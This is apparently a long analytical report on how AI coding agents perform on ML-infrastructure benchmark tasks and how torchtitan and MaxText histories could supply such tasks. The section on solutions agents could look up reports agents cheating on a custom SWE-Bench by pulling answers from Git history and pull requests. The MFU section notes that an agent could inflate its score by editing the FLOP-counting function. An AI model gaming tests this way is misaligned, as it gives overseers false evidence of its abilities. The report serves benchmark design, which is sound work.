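| GLM 5.3 | 7 (36.8%) | 5 (26.3%) | 9 (25.0%) | 84.4% | 149.5 |

HY4 preview passed more of the individual Megatron-LM tests than GPT-6 Sol but resolved two fewer tasks, because tasks earn no partial credit. The six models do not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude or Gemini model, so 38.9% may not be the best score an agent could have achieved in October 2026.

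Across all three projects, the six models submitted 216 patches, of which 102 passed the official tests. The probes rejected 33 of those 102 (32%). They rejected 13 of the 58 passing patches on Megatron-LM (22%) and 17 of the 35 on verl (49%). GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven verl tasks but passed both the tests and the probes on only three. The rejection rate may be lower on Megatron-LM because its developers wrote better tests, or because the agent wrote weaker probes for their changes.

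The vLLM tasks were much harder, and each model resolved only one of the ten. The probes explain little of this difficulty, because no model resolved more than two even under the official tests.

Deng and colleagues also gave agents the developers' own pull request descriptions instead of the rewritten prompts. They write in their abstract that no model resolved any task this way, but they tested only GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. Both models scored zero when grading included the probes.

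This was almost certain to happen, because the probes call functions by names that an ordinary description has no reason to list. The experiment shows that the probes need the matching prompt, but it cannot measure how well agents work from an ordinary description. A fair test of that would need probes that don't depend on particular names, or an engineer to connect the probes to each agent's code.

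### How the agents failed

Deng and colleagues examined the 180 patches from the five models other than GPT-6 Sol and sorted most of the failures into three classes. A patch can have errors in more than one class.

| Class | What goes wrong | Megatron-LM (95 patches) | All projects (180 patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The code crashes or does not fit the surrounding program | 30 | 85 |
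| Behavioural | The values are correct, but the code misses another requirement, such as saving memory | 22 | 51 |
| Numerical | The code runs but computes wrong values | 7 | 24 |

Many of the structural errors were basic, such as a missing function or a call with the wrong arguments. Others involved state, which is data that must persist between calls, such as a cache or a counter. An official test that makes a single call and checks the result will not detect that the call left the cache damaged. In 15 of the 35 patches with such an error, only the hidden probes detected it.

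None of the numerical errors came from rounding alone. One patch for pull request 2440 gave an indexer loss of 19.95 where the correct loss was zero, far too large a difference to have come from the hardware. Other agents summed gradients across data-parallel GPUs instead of averaging them. This surprised Deng and colleagues, because in their experience getting the algorithm right is easier than matching the precision.

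Megatron-LM accounted for 14 of the 17 patches that failed to save memory, time or communication. Agents rarely looked for these failures themselves. In 94 of the 103 runs that Deng and colleagues recorded in detail, the agent wrote its own tests. These tests contained 5,532 individual checks, fewer than 2% of which concerned resources. Eleven of the recorded runs failed a resource test, and the agent had checked resource use in only one of them.

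On vLLM, the most common behavioural errors appeared only under particular conditions, often with CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph is a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay quickly without running the surrounding Python code again. If that Python code adds one to a counter on every call, the counter stops rising during replay. An agent that tests only without CUDA graphs will see the counter work. Four tasks centre on CUDA graphs, and 60% of the patches for them had an error that appeared only under particular conditions, compared with 15% for the other tasks.

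These figures cover only failures that the tests could detect. They also depend on judgement, since Deng and colleagues labelled groups of failures by reading the failed checks alongside the prompts and the code.

### The cost in GPUs

A run can occupy an eight-GPU machine for up to two and a half hours, or 20 GPU-hours. The 36 tasks can therefore take up to 720 GPU-hours per model, not counting grading. GPT-6 Sol was the fastest, averaging 43.9 minutes per task, so its runs used about 211 GPU-hours in total. Kimi K3's runs used about 655.

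The GPUs may cost more than the model. At the prices Deng and colleagues paid, GPT-6 Sol's 36 runs cost about $193 in model fees. The GPUs cost more than that if each one costs over about 92 cents an hour. Deng and colleagues reduced the storage for the Megatron-LM software environments from 80.7 to 34.8 GB by sharing parts between tasks, but this does not reduce GPU time.

They suggest that simulating several GPUs on fewer GPUs or on CPUs might reduce the cost. Simulation could reveal that an agent had summed gradients instead of averaging them. It would be less useful for judging whether a patch saves time, because that depends on the speed of real chips and the links between them.

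### How reliable the figures are

Deng and colleagues ran each model only once on each task, presumably because of the cost. An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which would change its Megatron-LM score by 5.3 percentage points. If we treat the 19 tasks as a random sample from many similar ones, a standard 95% confidence interval around GPT-6 Sol's 52.6% runs from about 32% to 73%. The interval would be wider if it also accounted for experts having chosen the tasks.

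The ranking is uncertain too. GPT-6 Sol resolved 14 of the 36 tasks and GLM 5.3 resolved nine. The evidence for GPT-6 Sol would be strongest if it resolved the same nine tasks and five more, but two equally good agents would still produce a result that one-sided about one time in 16. Differences of one or two tasks, such as the one between GPT-6 Sol and HY4 preview, are very weak evidence of which model is better.

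The time limit affected some models more than others. On Megatron-LM, GLM 5.3 averaged 149.5 minutes and Kimi K3 148.1, against a limit of 150, so almost all of their runs must have reached the limit or come very close. Deng and colleagues graded whatever patch existed when time ran out, so a faster provider might have raised these two models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are uncertain for a different reason. Deng and colleagues noted that the service may have been running a degraded version of the model when they tested it between 21 and 24 September.

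#### Probes that reject correct patches

A hidden probe can make the opposite error from a weak official test by rejecting a correct patch just because it differs from the developers' solution in some harmless way. Deng and colleagues check each probe against several wrong patches but only one correct patch, the reference, so their check cannot reveal this error.

*SWE-ABS* suggests how common the fault may be. Yu and colleagues instructed a language model to find and loosen tests that were tied too closely to the reference patch, and they also tried alternative patches that other models judged correct. When they then inspected all 500 tasks by hand, 53 (10.6%) still had such tests. They corrected these tests before calculating their main results. When the 53 tasks were excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, so most of the effect did not depend on those tasks.

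InfraDev's interface contract gives an agent the names that the probes will call, which should prevent one common cause of false rejections. But the prompt template requires the authoring agent to withhold the tolerances and scales that the tests check, so the risk of false rejection varies from probe to probe. For example, one programmer might sum the indexer loss over all tokens and another might average it. Both versions could be sensible, but a probe that expected a particular total would reject the average, while a probe that checked whether matching distributions give zero loss would accept both.

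The probes rejected three of GPT-6 Sol's patches on Megatron-LM, so mistaken rejections could have reduced its total by at most three resolved tasks. If all three patches were correct, its resolved rate would be 68.4% instead of 52.6%. The lower figure may still include some faulty patches, because probes can miss errors and the tasks without probes have only the official tests.

Another possible problem is that tests involving several GPUs sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Engineers call such tests "flaky", and NVIDIA marked a test of the indexer loss's gradient this way in Megatron Core 0.18.0. InfraDev's three consecutive runs catch many flaky probes but not all. A probe that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, and it would then reject one correct patch in ten.

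#### Solutions that agents could look up

The solutions to all 36 tasks are on GitHub. The prompt tells agents not to look up the original pull request, but an instruction is a weak safeguard. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own merged pull requests. Agents found solutions in the Git history, through GitHub's command-line tool and in the pull requests themselves, so the company had to audit the work logs and block these routes.

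A model may also have been trained on a solution, which no restriction during the run can prevent. Both problems would raise scores, whereas false rejections lower them, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. A builder could reduce the first problem by cutting off the agent's internet access, and the second by adding new changes as the projects merge them. Deng and colleagues rely on experts to choose every task, which makes regular updates slow.

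#### The gain from the skill

Deng and colleagues used their analysis of the failures to write a skill for agents to load before they start work. Its instructions are to check every caller of a changed function, compare new calculations with a simple version, and measure memory, time or communication when the task requires reducing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's resolved rate on Megatron-LM rose from 42.1% to 52.6% with the skill.

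That is an increase from eight tasks to ten. If luck alone decided those two tasks, both would still change from failure to success one time in four. Part of the gain could also come from the service recovering after the possible degradation of GPT-5.6 Sol in September, if the run with the skill took place on other dates.

The advice also draws on failures from the same tasks. Deng and colleagues did not include any answers in the skill, but it mentions a loss that must be zero and gradients that agents must average across GPUs, and agents had gotten both wrong on InfraDev. A better test would use Megatron-LM changes that were not in the failure analysis and run each task several times with the skill and several times without it.

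## torchtitan and how Meta trains its models

InfraDev includes no tasks from torchtitan, a training framework that engineers at Meta develop in public. Torchtitan shows how to train language models on many GPUs with PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library that Meta started. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 7,000 lines in torchtitan's core code and 93,000 in Megatron-LM's. Twelve of the paper's 13 authors did the work at Meta, but there appears to be no public evidence that Meta trains its main models with torchtitan.

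### How the model definition stays unchanged

Torchtitan's developers keep the definition of a model separate from the code that divides it among GPUs. For example, Huang (2026), in *Config-Based Sharding and Full DTensor Adoption in TorchTitan*, shows the feed-forward part of a layer, which takes one line:

`self.w2(F.silu(self.w1(x)) * self.w3(x))`

The line multiplies a token's vector, x, by the matrices w1 and w3, combines the two results and multiplies the combined result by w2. Nothing in it is specific to GPUs. In Llama 3.1 8B, w1 has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 59 million numbers. If an engineer trains this model on eight GPUs, with 2-way tensor parallelism and 4-way data parallelism, the version of torchtitan that Liang and colleagues describe prepares the model in six steps.

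1. **Outline the model.** The program first creates the model on a "meta device", which records the shape of each matrix but reserves no memory for the contents.
2. **Apply tensor parallelism.** A plan states how to split each matrix. It divides w1 into two halves of 7,168 rows. PyTorch represents the result as a DTensor, or distributed tensor, which behaves like the whole matrix but records which part each GPU holds.
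3. **Choose what to recompute.** To save memory, the program can discard some intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again in the backward pass.
4. **Compile each layer.** PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, merges small operations into fewer kernels. Llama's layers all have the same structure, so the compiler can do this once and reuse the result.
5. **Shard the parameters.** Instead of giving each of the four data-parallel groups a full copy of the model, torchtitan uses fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). This divides each half of w1 among four GPUs, so every GPU stores 1,792 rows. The four GPUs gather the whole half when they need it.
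6. **Fill in the weights.** Each GPU reserves memory for its own rows and sets their starting values.

The checkpoint records where each GPU's rows belong in the whole matrix, so the engineer could later restart on four GPUs without tensor parallelism, and each would load the 3,584 rows it needs. The line of code that defines the feed-forward calculation stays the same throughout.

The developers have since rewritten much of this process. Each model used to have its own function, `apply_tp`, for the second step. In August 2026, Huang described a replacement in which engineers give each part of the model a configuration for dividing its weights, inputs and outputs. Later that month, *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) announced that torchtitan now computes with ordinary tensors by default and uses DTensors only to store parameters and gradients.

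The new method's main benefit is speed. With DTensors, PyTorch spent time checking how the inputs to every operation were divided. In tests of small models on eight H100s, the new method was 42% to 46% faster without compilation and 5% to 9% faster with it. Engineers now have to specify the communication between GPUs explicitly. Most of these instructions are still outside the model definition, but Pawakapan notes that they may eventually move into it.

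### The 2025 paper's experiments

Liang and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 models of three sizes on H100 GPUs, adding techniques in stages.

| Model | GPUs | Baseline | Added technique | Tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | FSDP | Compilation and FP8 | 6,258 to 9,409 | 50% |
| 8B | 128 | FSDP | Compilation and FP8 | 5,645 to 9,319 | 65% |
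| 70B | 256 | FSDP, tensor parallelism, compilation and FP8 | Asynchronous tensor parallelism | 897 to 1,010 | 13% |
| 405B | 512 | All of the above, plus pipeline parallelism with 1F1B | Interleaved 1F1B | 100 to 130 | 30% |

Asynchronous tensor parallelism splits a matrix multiplication into pieces so that GPUs can exchange one piece while computing the next. Interleaved 1F1B gives each GPU several small groups of layers instead of one large group, which reduces idle time in the pipeline.

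Liang and colleagues measure every gain against torchtitan without the added technique, so the results don't show whether torchtitan is faster than Megatron-LM. They compare it with other frameworks only by features and lines of code. Most of the largest gain comes from FP8, since compilation alone made the 8B model only 15% faster on 128 GPUs.

To check correctness, the TorchTitan paper trains the 8B model for 3,000 steps with FSDP alone and compares its loss curve with those of runs that combined more techniques. This comparison would reveal a large error in the added techniques, but not an error in FSDP, which the paper assumes is correct.

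The project has since expanded beyond Llama 3.1. Someone requested support for mixture-of-experts models in a GitHub issue in April 2024, and the June 2025 version of the paper still listed this work as ongoing. By 2026 torchtitan could train several such models. PyTorch reported a 30.2% speedup for one of them, Llama 4 Scout, from using the 8-bit format MXFP8. According to 01Cloud (2025), a brief second-hand account, AMD and Meta's PyTorch team ran torchtitan on 1,024 AMD GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

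Torchtitan also works with other software for reinforcement learning. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which torchtitan trained a small Qwen3 model and vLLM generated its answers. Both programs computed exactly the same numbers.

In September 2026, Ruisi Zhang reported on PyTorch's *Distributed* page that she had reproduced the first 23% of the pre-training loss curve of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The run took four days on 512 H100s, or about 49,000 GPU-hours. Zhang called this the first step towards a "model factory", in which AI agents would use torchtitan to test research ideas on progressively larger models.

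### Evidence on Meta's internal training

Meta's engineers have described torchtitan both as a demonstration and as a tool for production. Liang and colleagues call it "production-ready" in their paper. Alluxio's announcement of a talk by Tianyu Liu, the paper's second author, calls it a "proof-of-concept" in "a clean, minimal codebase". The talk's title also contains the words "production ready", so the project's growth cannot fully explain the difference.

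Liang and colleagues use "production ready" to refer to features that a long training run needs. Torchtitan can save checkpoints in the background, which reduced the delay from checkpointing the 8B model by a factor of 5 to 15. It also works with Flight Recorder, a PyTorch tool that logs communication between GPUs and helps engineers find out why a job stopped. These features could support production training, but the paper describes no production run at Meta. Liang and colleagues thank researchers at IBM for evaluating torchtitan as a production platform.

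The experiments were also far smaller than Meta's own training. Citing the Llama 3 report, Liang and colleagues write that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, 31 times as many as in their largest test. Training on 15 trillion tokens took 30.84 million GPU-hours. At torchtitan's 130 tokens per second per GPU, it would take about 32 million. The comparison is rough because the torchtitan test used FP8 and H100s with a lower power limit than usual.

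A similar speed per GPU does not show that torchtitan could have completed the full training run. The run would have taken seven years on 512 GPUs, and on 16,000 torchtitan would have had to recover from frequent hardware failures, which a short speed test hardly measures.

Torchtitan was probably too new to have trained Llama 3.1. Meta released the 405B model in July 2024, after training that took 30.84 million GPU-hours, or 80 days on 16,000 GPUs without interruptions. In April 2024, torchtitan's public issue list still included checking that the program could evaluate a model or use it for inference.

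Meta has published little about the software behind its newer models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls Muse Spark the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". In a passage in Feedbagel's *Muse Spark AI Model Development for Personal Superintelligence Scaling*, Meta adds that it rebuilt its pretraining stack over nine months, improving model architecture, optimization and data curation. The new stack could include all, part or none of torchtitan. Meta's engineers do not appear to have said publicly that the company trains Llama or Muse models with torchtitan, keeps a private fork of it or copies features between it and an internal framework.

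PyTorch is a more likely connection between torchtitan and Meta's internal framework. Liang and colleagues write that torchtitan's design influenced several features of PyTorch's distributed library, including the current version of FSDP. If Meta's internal framework uses that library, it benefits from work that engineers first tested in torchtitan. In a May 2026 post in PyTorch's developer log, Animesh Jain wrote that "frontier training frameworks" had exposed problems in the compiler, but he did not name the frameworks.

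The development of spmd_types, the library behind torchtitan's new default method, offers another hint. In *Parallel Agents ❤️ Sapling*, PyTorch engineer Edward Yang describes developing it with Sapling, the version control system that Meta uses internally. He was also testing it on an unnamed "realistic codebase". That could be a private training framework at Meta, but it could also be torchtitan, and anyone can use Sapling.

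The clearest evidence that developers train large models with torchtitan comes from outside Meta. In *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka (2026) describes how his team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in a month, using 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs and "torchtitan only". Poolside, which builds coding models, turned to torchtitan when it replaced its own pretraining code, which ran fast but had become hard to change. Tasks from torchtitan therefore resemble real work at some AI developers but provide only weak evidence about Meta.

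### What the history offers as tasks

Torchtitan is a public-first repository, where Meta's engineers open issues, propose changes and review each other's work on GitHub. In the README, PyTorch calls torchtitan a "clean-room implementation", which usually means that engineers wrote the code from scratch instead of copying an existing program. This suggests that torchtitan is not an edited extract of Meta's internal framework.

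The small codebase makes tasks easier for an evaluator to understand, but limits the number of large ones. InfraDev considered only pull requests that changed at least 1,000 lines, which would have been a seventh of the core torchtitan code that Liang and colleagues counted. Developers may also split large projects across many pull requests. Huang's redesign affected the models, the training loop, pipeline parallelism and PyTorch's FSDP code, and he credits colleagues with parts of it. A builder could use one of these pull requests as a task, but its purpose might be clear only from the whole series.

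New ideas in torchtitan start in a folder called `experiments`, which has its own rules for contributors. If a task is based on a feature that later moved from there into the core code, the agent's copy of the repository may already contain an early version of the solution. The task builder then has to search the snapshot and delete the relevant experiment without breaking other code, whereas with Megatron-LM she can remove the dev branch.

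#### Tests of numerical equality

Torchtitan's developers use a strict test for code changes that should not affect a model's results. In one case, Huang trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with the old and new code, using the same random seed and deterministic settings. The loss and gradient norm were identical to the last bit for every combination of parallelism methods he tested.

A benchmark builder could do the same with an agent's patch, running the snapshot with and without the patch on the same machine and comparing the results. She wouldn't need recorded values from the developers' GPUs. The test could catch errors too small to see on a loss curve, but to pass it, the patch would also have to reproduce any numerical error in the old code.

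Requiring exact equality is too strict when a change alters the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Splitting a sum between GPUs can have the same effect. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) therefore does not promise identical results for mathematically equal calculations, and ezyang (2025) warns that compiled code may not match uncompiled code exactly. In these cases, the builder has to decide how large a difference to allow.

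Some early changes also lacked numerical tests. In April 2024, a developer opened an issue asking for a test that would keep checking the results of a normalization kernel already in use.

#### Checks on one GPU

The new spmd_types library could let some tests run on fewer GPUs. Its type checker records whether GPUs hold the same values, different values or partial sums that they still have to add. In the tensor-parallel example from Megatron-LM, each GPU ended with a partial result. If an agent forgot to add these results, the checker could report the mistake on a single GPU, because it can simulate a group of several. It probably would not detect that an agent had summed gradients instead of averaging them, since the types do not record the size of the numbers. It also cannot measure speed.

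Yang says he wrote his code for the library entirely with AI, mainly Anthropic's Claude, and read every line. If tasks were drawn from the library, the reference patches would therefore be largely the work of a language model, and an agent's score would be harder to interpret as a comparison with human engineers. Newer changes to PyTorch have the same problem, because AI models wrote many of them, according to a May 2026 post by Yang in the developer log.

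### Why old commits are hard to run

Torchtitan often uses PyTorch features that are only days old. According to the README, people who run torchtitan from source should install a nightly build of PyTorch, a version that the PyTorch project produces automatically every day. Even torchtitan's stable releases specify particular nightly builds of PyTorch and torchao, a library for low-precision training.

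For a commit between releases, the builder has to work out which PyTorch build the engineers used, because torchtitan does not declare a required version, as noted in verl's instructions for combining the two projects. The commit's date helps, but a build from the day before may lack a feature the commit needs, and one from a month later may have renamed or removed it. If the right build is no longer available for download, the builder has to compile PyTorch from source. CANN, the Huawei software project that adapts torchtitan to the company's chips, specifies a build from 17 March 2026 and an exact commit of another component.

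Even if a program runs on the wrong build, its results may be misleading. Sirovatka's team lost 10% of its training speed just by upgrading PyTorch. A difference that large could hide the effect of an agent's optimization, so a builder should measure the snapshot, the reference patch and the agent's patch on the same build.

The problem may be easing, since torchtitan 0.3.0 works with PyTorch 2.13.0, a stable version, according to verl's *TorchTitan Backend*. But the spmd_types method needs PyTorch 2.14 or later, so a builder who uses 2.13.0 has to leave out some of the newest work.

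Torchtitan's history also omits work that its developers did in PyTorch. PyTorch's *Making PT2 Symbolic Tracing Reliable for Distributed Workloads* (2026) describes an attempt to record a whole training step of torchtitan's DeepSeek-V3 model as a single graph of operations. Some parts of PyTorch treated changing batch sizes as fixed numbers, and others stopped with an error. The engineers needed 11 fixes across PyTorch's compiler, distributed tensors and attention code. An agent that could edit only torchtitan might work around some of these problems but could not make the same fixes.

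### Pull request 1721 as a task

Pull request 1721, from October 2025, illustrates both the value of the public reviews and the difficulty with nightly builds. In it, H-Huang (2025), who appears to be Howard Huang, one of the paper's authors, combined pipeline and expert parallelism so that computation on one micro-batch could overlap with communication for another, as in DeepSeek's DualPipe.

A builder would first have to confirm that the maintainers merged the change and find the final version. The pull request's original title included "Dont land", and a reviewer still had questions after H-Huang marked the pull request as ready on 8 October.

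The task would start from torchtitan just before the merge, with a PyTorch build that includes a supporting change, number 162016. H-Huang had just merged that change into PyTorch and expected torchtitan's automated tests to keep failing until the next nightly build included it. Whoever builds the task should therefore try a PyTorch build from about 9 October and run the reference patch on it. With an older build, an agent would also have to make the PyTorch change, which is a different and harder task.

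The official tests would be those the developers merged with the change. The builder should check whether these tests measure overlap. If they only train a small model for a few steps, an agent could pass by adding the new setting but still running the two micro-batches one after the other.

Two of Tianyu Liu's review comments could be turned into hidden probes. He asked for speed measurements with the overlap on and off. A probe could make the same comparison, or use a recording of GPU activity to check that transfers and computation happen at the same time. He also suggested testing a 16-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs if the new feature works with selective activation checkpointing, which recomputes some intermediate results to save memory. A second probe could turn on both features together.

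The builder could add a third probe that compares the loss and gradients with those from a run without overlap. All the probes would need a time limit, because GPUs that start their transfers in incompatible orders can wait for each other forever. The speed comparison may need more hardware than the other probes. Eight GPUs in one machine exchange tokens over fast NVLink connections, which leaves less delay to hide, so a correct patch might be only slightly faster than the original code.

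## MaxText and how Google trains its models

MaxText is Google's public library for training large language models. It is written in Python with JAX, Google's numerical computing system, which runs on GPUs and on Google's own TPU accelerators. MaxText's documentation covers pre-training and post-training, including reinforcement learning. In a version of the README from around the start of 2026, Google encourages users to "fork and modify" the code.

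MaxText relies on other libraries for much of its functionality. According to its guide to the JAX ecosystem, Flax defines the models, Optax provides optimizers, Orbax saves checkpoints, Grain loads data, Qwix converts numbers to smaller formats and Tunix handles fine-tuning. An improvement to checkpointing will therefore probably appear in Orbax's commit history rather than MaxText's.

### What XLA does to the tasks

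An engineer using MaxText only annotates each matrix with how to divide it between chips. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) explains that XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, then generates the communication between the chips. In Megatron-LM, an engineer who splits a matrix between GPUs also has to program them to add up their partial results.

If an agent divides a matrix by rows where columns would be better, XLA inserts an extra exchange. The answer is still correct, but training is slower, so an evaluator who checks only the answer would miss the mistake.

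XLA also determines how to combine operations and reuse memory, which is why Google describes MaxText as largely "optimization-free". Much of the performance work is therefore in XLA's repository, and some is in libraries of hand-written kernels. *Onboard ragged sorting kernels from tpu inference to maxtext* (NuojCheng, 2026), a draft pull request, proposes adding two kernels that move tokens to their experts and back. Their development history is in a separate project, tpu-inference.

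In *MaxKernel*, Google describes AI agents that cut the running time of a hand-optimised TPU kernel for DeepSeek's form of attention from 3.12 to 2.856 milliseconds. Someone building evaluation tasks from MaxText's commits alone would find few of this kind.

Agents also have to wait for the compiler. On the Gemma 4 job, the first training step took three to eight extra minutes while XLA compiled the program. At five minutes of compilation each, 30 attempts would use up the 150 minutes that InfraDev allows for a task.

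MaxText can compile a job without a TPU. The example in its 2024 README compiles a job for 512 TPU chips on a single machine, which needs only an ordinary CPU. If the job needs more memory than the chips have, the compiler reports the same error as it would on the real hardware. An evaluator can therefore check whether a patched job fits in memory without renting the chips.

### Model FLOPs utilization

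Engineers often summarise training speed as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's maximum speed, in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. MaxText's *Performance metrics* gives the formula:

MFU = model FLOPs per step / (step time × peak FLOPs per second)

The numerator counts the matrix multiplications in one forward and one backward pass. It excludes results that the program recomputes to save memory, so recomputation cannot raise the score.

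MaxText's *Understand logs and metrics* works through a run of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four TPU v5p chips. Each chip performs 764.67 trillion operations per step, and a step takes 5.667 seconds, which gives 134.9 trillion operations per second. The chip's peak is 459 trillion, so the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 29.4%. Google notes that the batch is too small and the texts too short for good efficiency.

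The same log lists 0.319 seconds for the second step, which implies an impossible MFU of 523%. The program probably recorded the time before the chips had finished, so an evaluator should discard the first few steps when measuring speed.

#### The change of July 2025

In July 2025, Google's engineers changed how MaxText counts the operations in attention. MaxText had been counting every pair of tokens, but a language model relates each token only to itself and earlier tokens, which is about half of the pairs. Pull request 1988 halved the count from 4 × s² × b × h × d to 2 × s² × b × h × d, where s is the number of tokens in each text, b is the number of texts in a batch, h is the number of attention heads and d is the size of each head.

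The change lowered the reported MFU without slowing training. Suppose attention accounts for 10% of the old count when texts are 8,000 tokens long, which is typical according to Google. Halving the attention count removes 5% of the total, so an MFU of 40% becomes 38%. At 128,000 tokens, attention needs 16 times as much computation per token while the other work stays the same, so its share of the old count rises to 64%. Halving it then lowers an MFU of 40% to 27%.

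Other organizations' figures may still count attention in full. NVIDIA reports an MFU of 51.17% for MaxText training Llama 3 70B on 128 H100 GPUs, based on 3.94 × 10¹⁵ operations for each 8,192-token sequence. That operation count matches the model's published dimensions only if attention is counted in full. Under the new rule, the same run's MFU would be about 48%.

An evaluator who compared an agent's MFU with a record from before the change could wrongly conclude that the agent had slowed training. An agent could also raise its score by editing the function that counts operations. Measuring tokens per second on the same model and hardware avoids both problems.

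### How Copybara moves code

Google uses Copybara to keep code in sync across repositories, often one confidential and one public. A team chooses one repository as authoritative, but engineers can still propose changes in the other. The example in Google's *Copybara* (2025) copies the tool's own public code into another repository in four steps.

1. Copybara reads the files from the origin, a public repository on GitHub.
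2. It applies transformations. Here it moves everything into a folder called `third_party/copybara` and corrects a path in the build files.
3. It writes the result to the destination. The configuration excludes a file called `README_INTERNAL.txt`, so Copybara doesn't delete the destination's own copy.
4. It adds a label to the commit message to record which version it copied. The next run starts from there.

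To publish confidential code, a company would reverse the direction and exclude the files it wanted to keep private. The configuration also determines who is listed as the author. On GitHub, Google runs the tool through an account called copybara-service, so a bot may appear to have added code that a person wrote.

### MaxText's link to Google's internal repository

MaxText's engineers write and review changes on GitHub, and the changes then appear to pass through Google's internal repository before they merge. For example, in pull request 2242, *Add vocabulary tiling to reduce redundant memory*, NuojCheng (2025) proposed a way to save memory during training. Colleagues commented on the code in public, and copybara-service merged it on 26 September 2025. The pull request's description cites a bug as `b/429255841` and a design document as `go/maxtext-vocab-tiling`, the forms Google uses for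 internal links.

The label "pull ready" provides more evidence. Some entries from 2024 in MaxText's *Pull requests* have it, and NuojCheng briefly added it to the kernel proposal in May 2026. According to Orbax's *How to Contribute*, automation in that project adds the label and imports the change into Google's internal review system. Once the Orbax team has approved and submitted the change there, it merges automatically on GitHub. MaxText uses the same label and bot, so it probably follows a similar process, although its own *How to Contribute* mentions only review through GitHub pull requests.

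The direction matters because it determines how much of the work is public. In MaxText, people open the pull requests and the bot merges them, so the code starts on GitHub. For T5X, an older Google training library, *Pull requests* lists many that copybara-service opened, which suggests that engineers wrote those changes internally. Google's *How to contribute* describes another project as "an export of a Google-internal repository". MaxText may also receive some changes from inside Google, which a task builder could look for by searching for pull requests that the bot opened.

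Libraries that MaxText depends on have similar links to Google's internal code. A merge commit in JAX ends with a `PiperOrigin-RevId` number, which refers to Piper, Google's internal repository. Flax's #3572 was rolled back "because of internal test breakages" and had to be repaired. According to OpenXLA's contributor guide, changes to XLA are tested on internal code from Google and hardware vendors after they are approved on GitHub. This doesn't prove that MaxText has the same checks, but a builder should expect some of MaxText's changes to include corrections whose cause is not public.

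MaxText is therefore closest to a public-first repository, though changes go through a private step before they are merged. Unlike Megatron-LM when it was a mirror, it gives task builders the reviewers' comments as well as the finished code.

### What Google has published about Gemini's training

Google has named JAX and Pathways as Gemini's training software in several documents. Pathways is Google's system for coordinating large numbers of accelerators from one program. *Gemini* (2023), the first technical report, explains that a single Python process can direct the whole training run. *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's smaller open models, describes the same approach and also mentions the XLA compiler. The software entry in Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* reads "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways."

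*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a much larger system, in which Google trained the models on several pods of 8,960 TPU chips each, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When some chips failed, the system lost tens of seconds and then continued with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Previously, it might have waited ten minutes or more for replacements.

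The system also checked for chips that silently computed wrong values. If a step produced suspicious results, the system repeated it and compared checksums from each chip. About 0.25% of steps were repeated, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. Google credits the single-controller design of Pathways with making both techniques relatively simple to build. Even if Gemini's engineers defined their models in MaxText, most of this work would be outside the MaxText repository.

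The descriptions of training in these documents don't mention MaxText. Google does promote MaxText to customers, and Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* calls it a "scalable reference for foundation model training". Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, introduce the company's JAX software alongside Ironwood, a TPU that they call the hardware behind Gemini. Their statement about Gemini concerns the chip and doesn't show that Gemini uses all of this software.

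Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it trains Gemini with MaxText, a private version of it or a separate framework. Public evidence indicates only that MaxText and Gemini's training both build on JAX, XLA and Pathways. MaxText's list of supported models includes Gemma but not Gemini. Gemma's inclusion doesn't show that Google trained it with MaxText, since the list also includes models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

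### Large runs and outside users

Google's 2024 README for MaxText mentions training on about 51,000 chips. An older README on GitHub reports tests on TPU v5e chips, in which a 16-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 61.10% on 256 chips and 54.65% on 8,192. Training was therefore about 29 times as fast with 32 times as many chips. These tests show that MaxText scales well, but they don't show whether Google uses it for Gemini.

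Companies outside Google use MaxText too. NVIDIA packages it for GPUs, and the build instructions for a July 2026 container (NVIDIA, 2026) specify an exact MaxText commit and delete a build step that conflicted with NVIDIA's other software. A task builder can use such a container as evidence that a particular version of MaxText can be made to work and as a record of how to do it.

In *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs*, Chen, Rehm and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a reinforcement learning system from MaxText, Tunix and a version of vLLM for TPUs. They found that when one program coordinated 128 chips, waiting for work on the host machines took up 36% of each step for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1% for a model with 405 billion. Letting each host manage its own requests made steps for the small model 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast.

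Two of the team's engineers also contributed 21 changes to the public projects. One of these, MaxText pull request 5289, gives users access to a change in another repository. That change stops the program from freeing and reallocating the KV cache whenever it loads new weights, which cut loading time from 3.53 to 0.55 seconds in a single test. The MaxText change would be a poor task on its own, because most of the improvement comes from code that the agent wouldn't have to write.

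### Models, moved files and tests

The copy of MaxText from around the start of 2026 contains 4,233 commits. An early version of the README still has "[TK]", an editor's mark for missing text, in place of the MFU and the number of chips. Google's engineers were evidently publishing unfinished work early on, which a polished snapshot release would have hidden.

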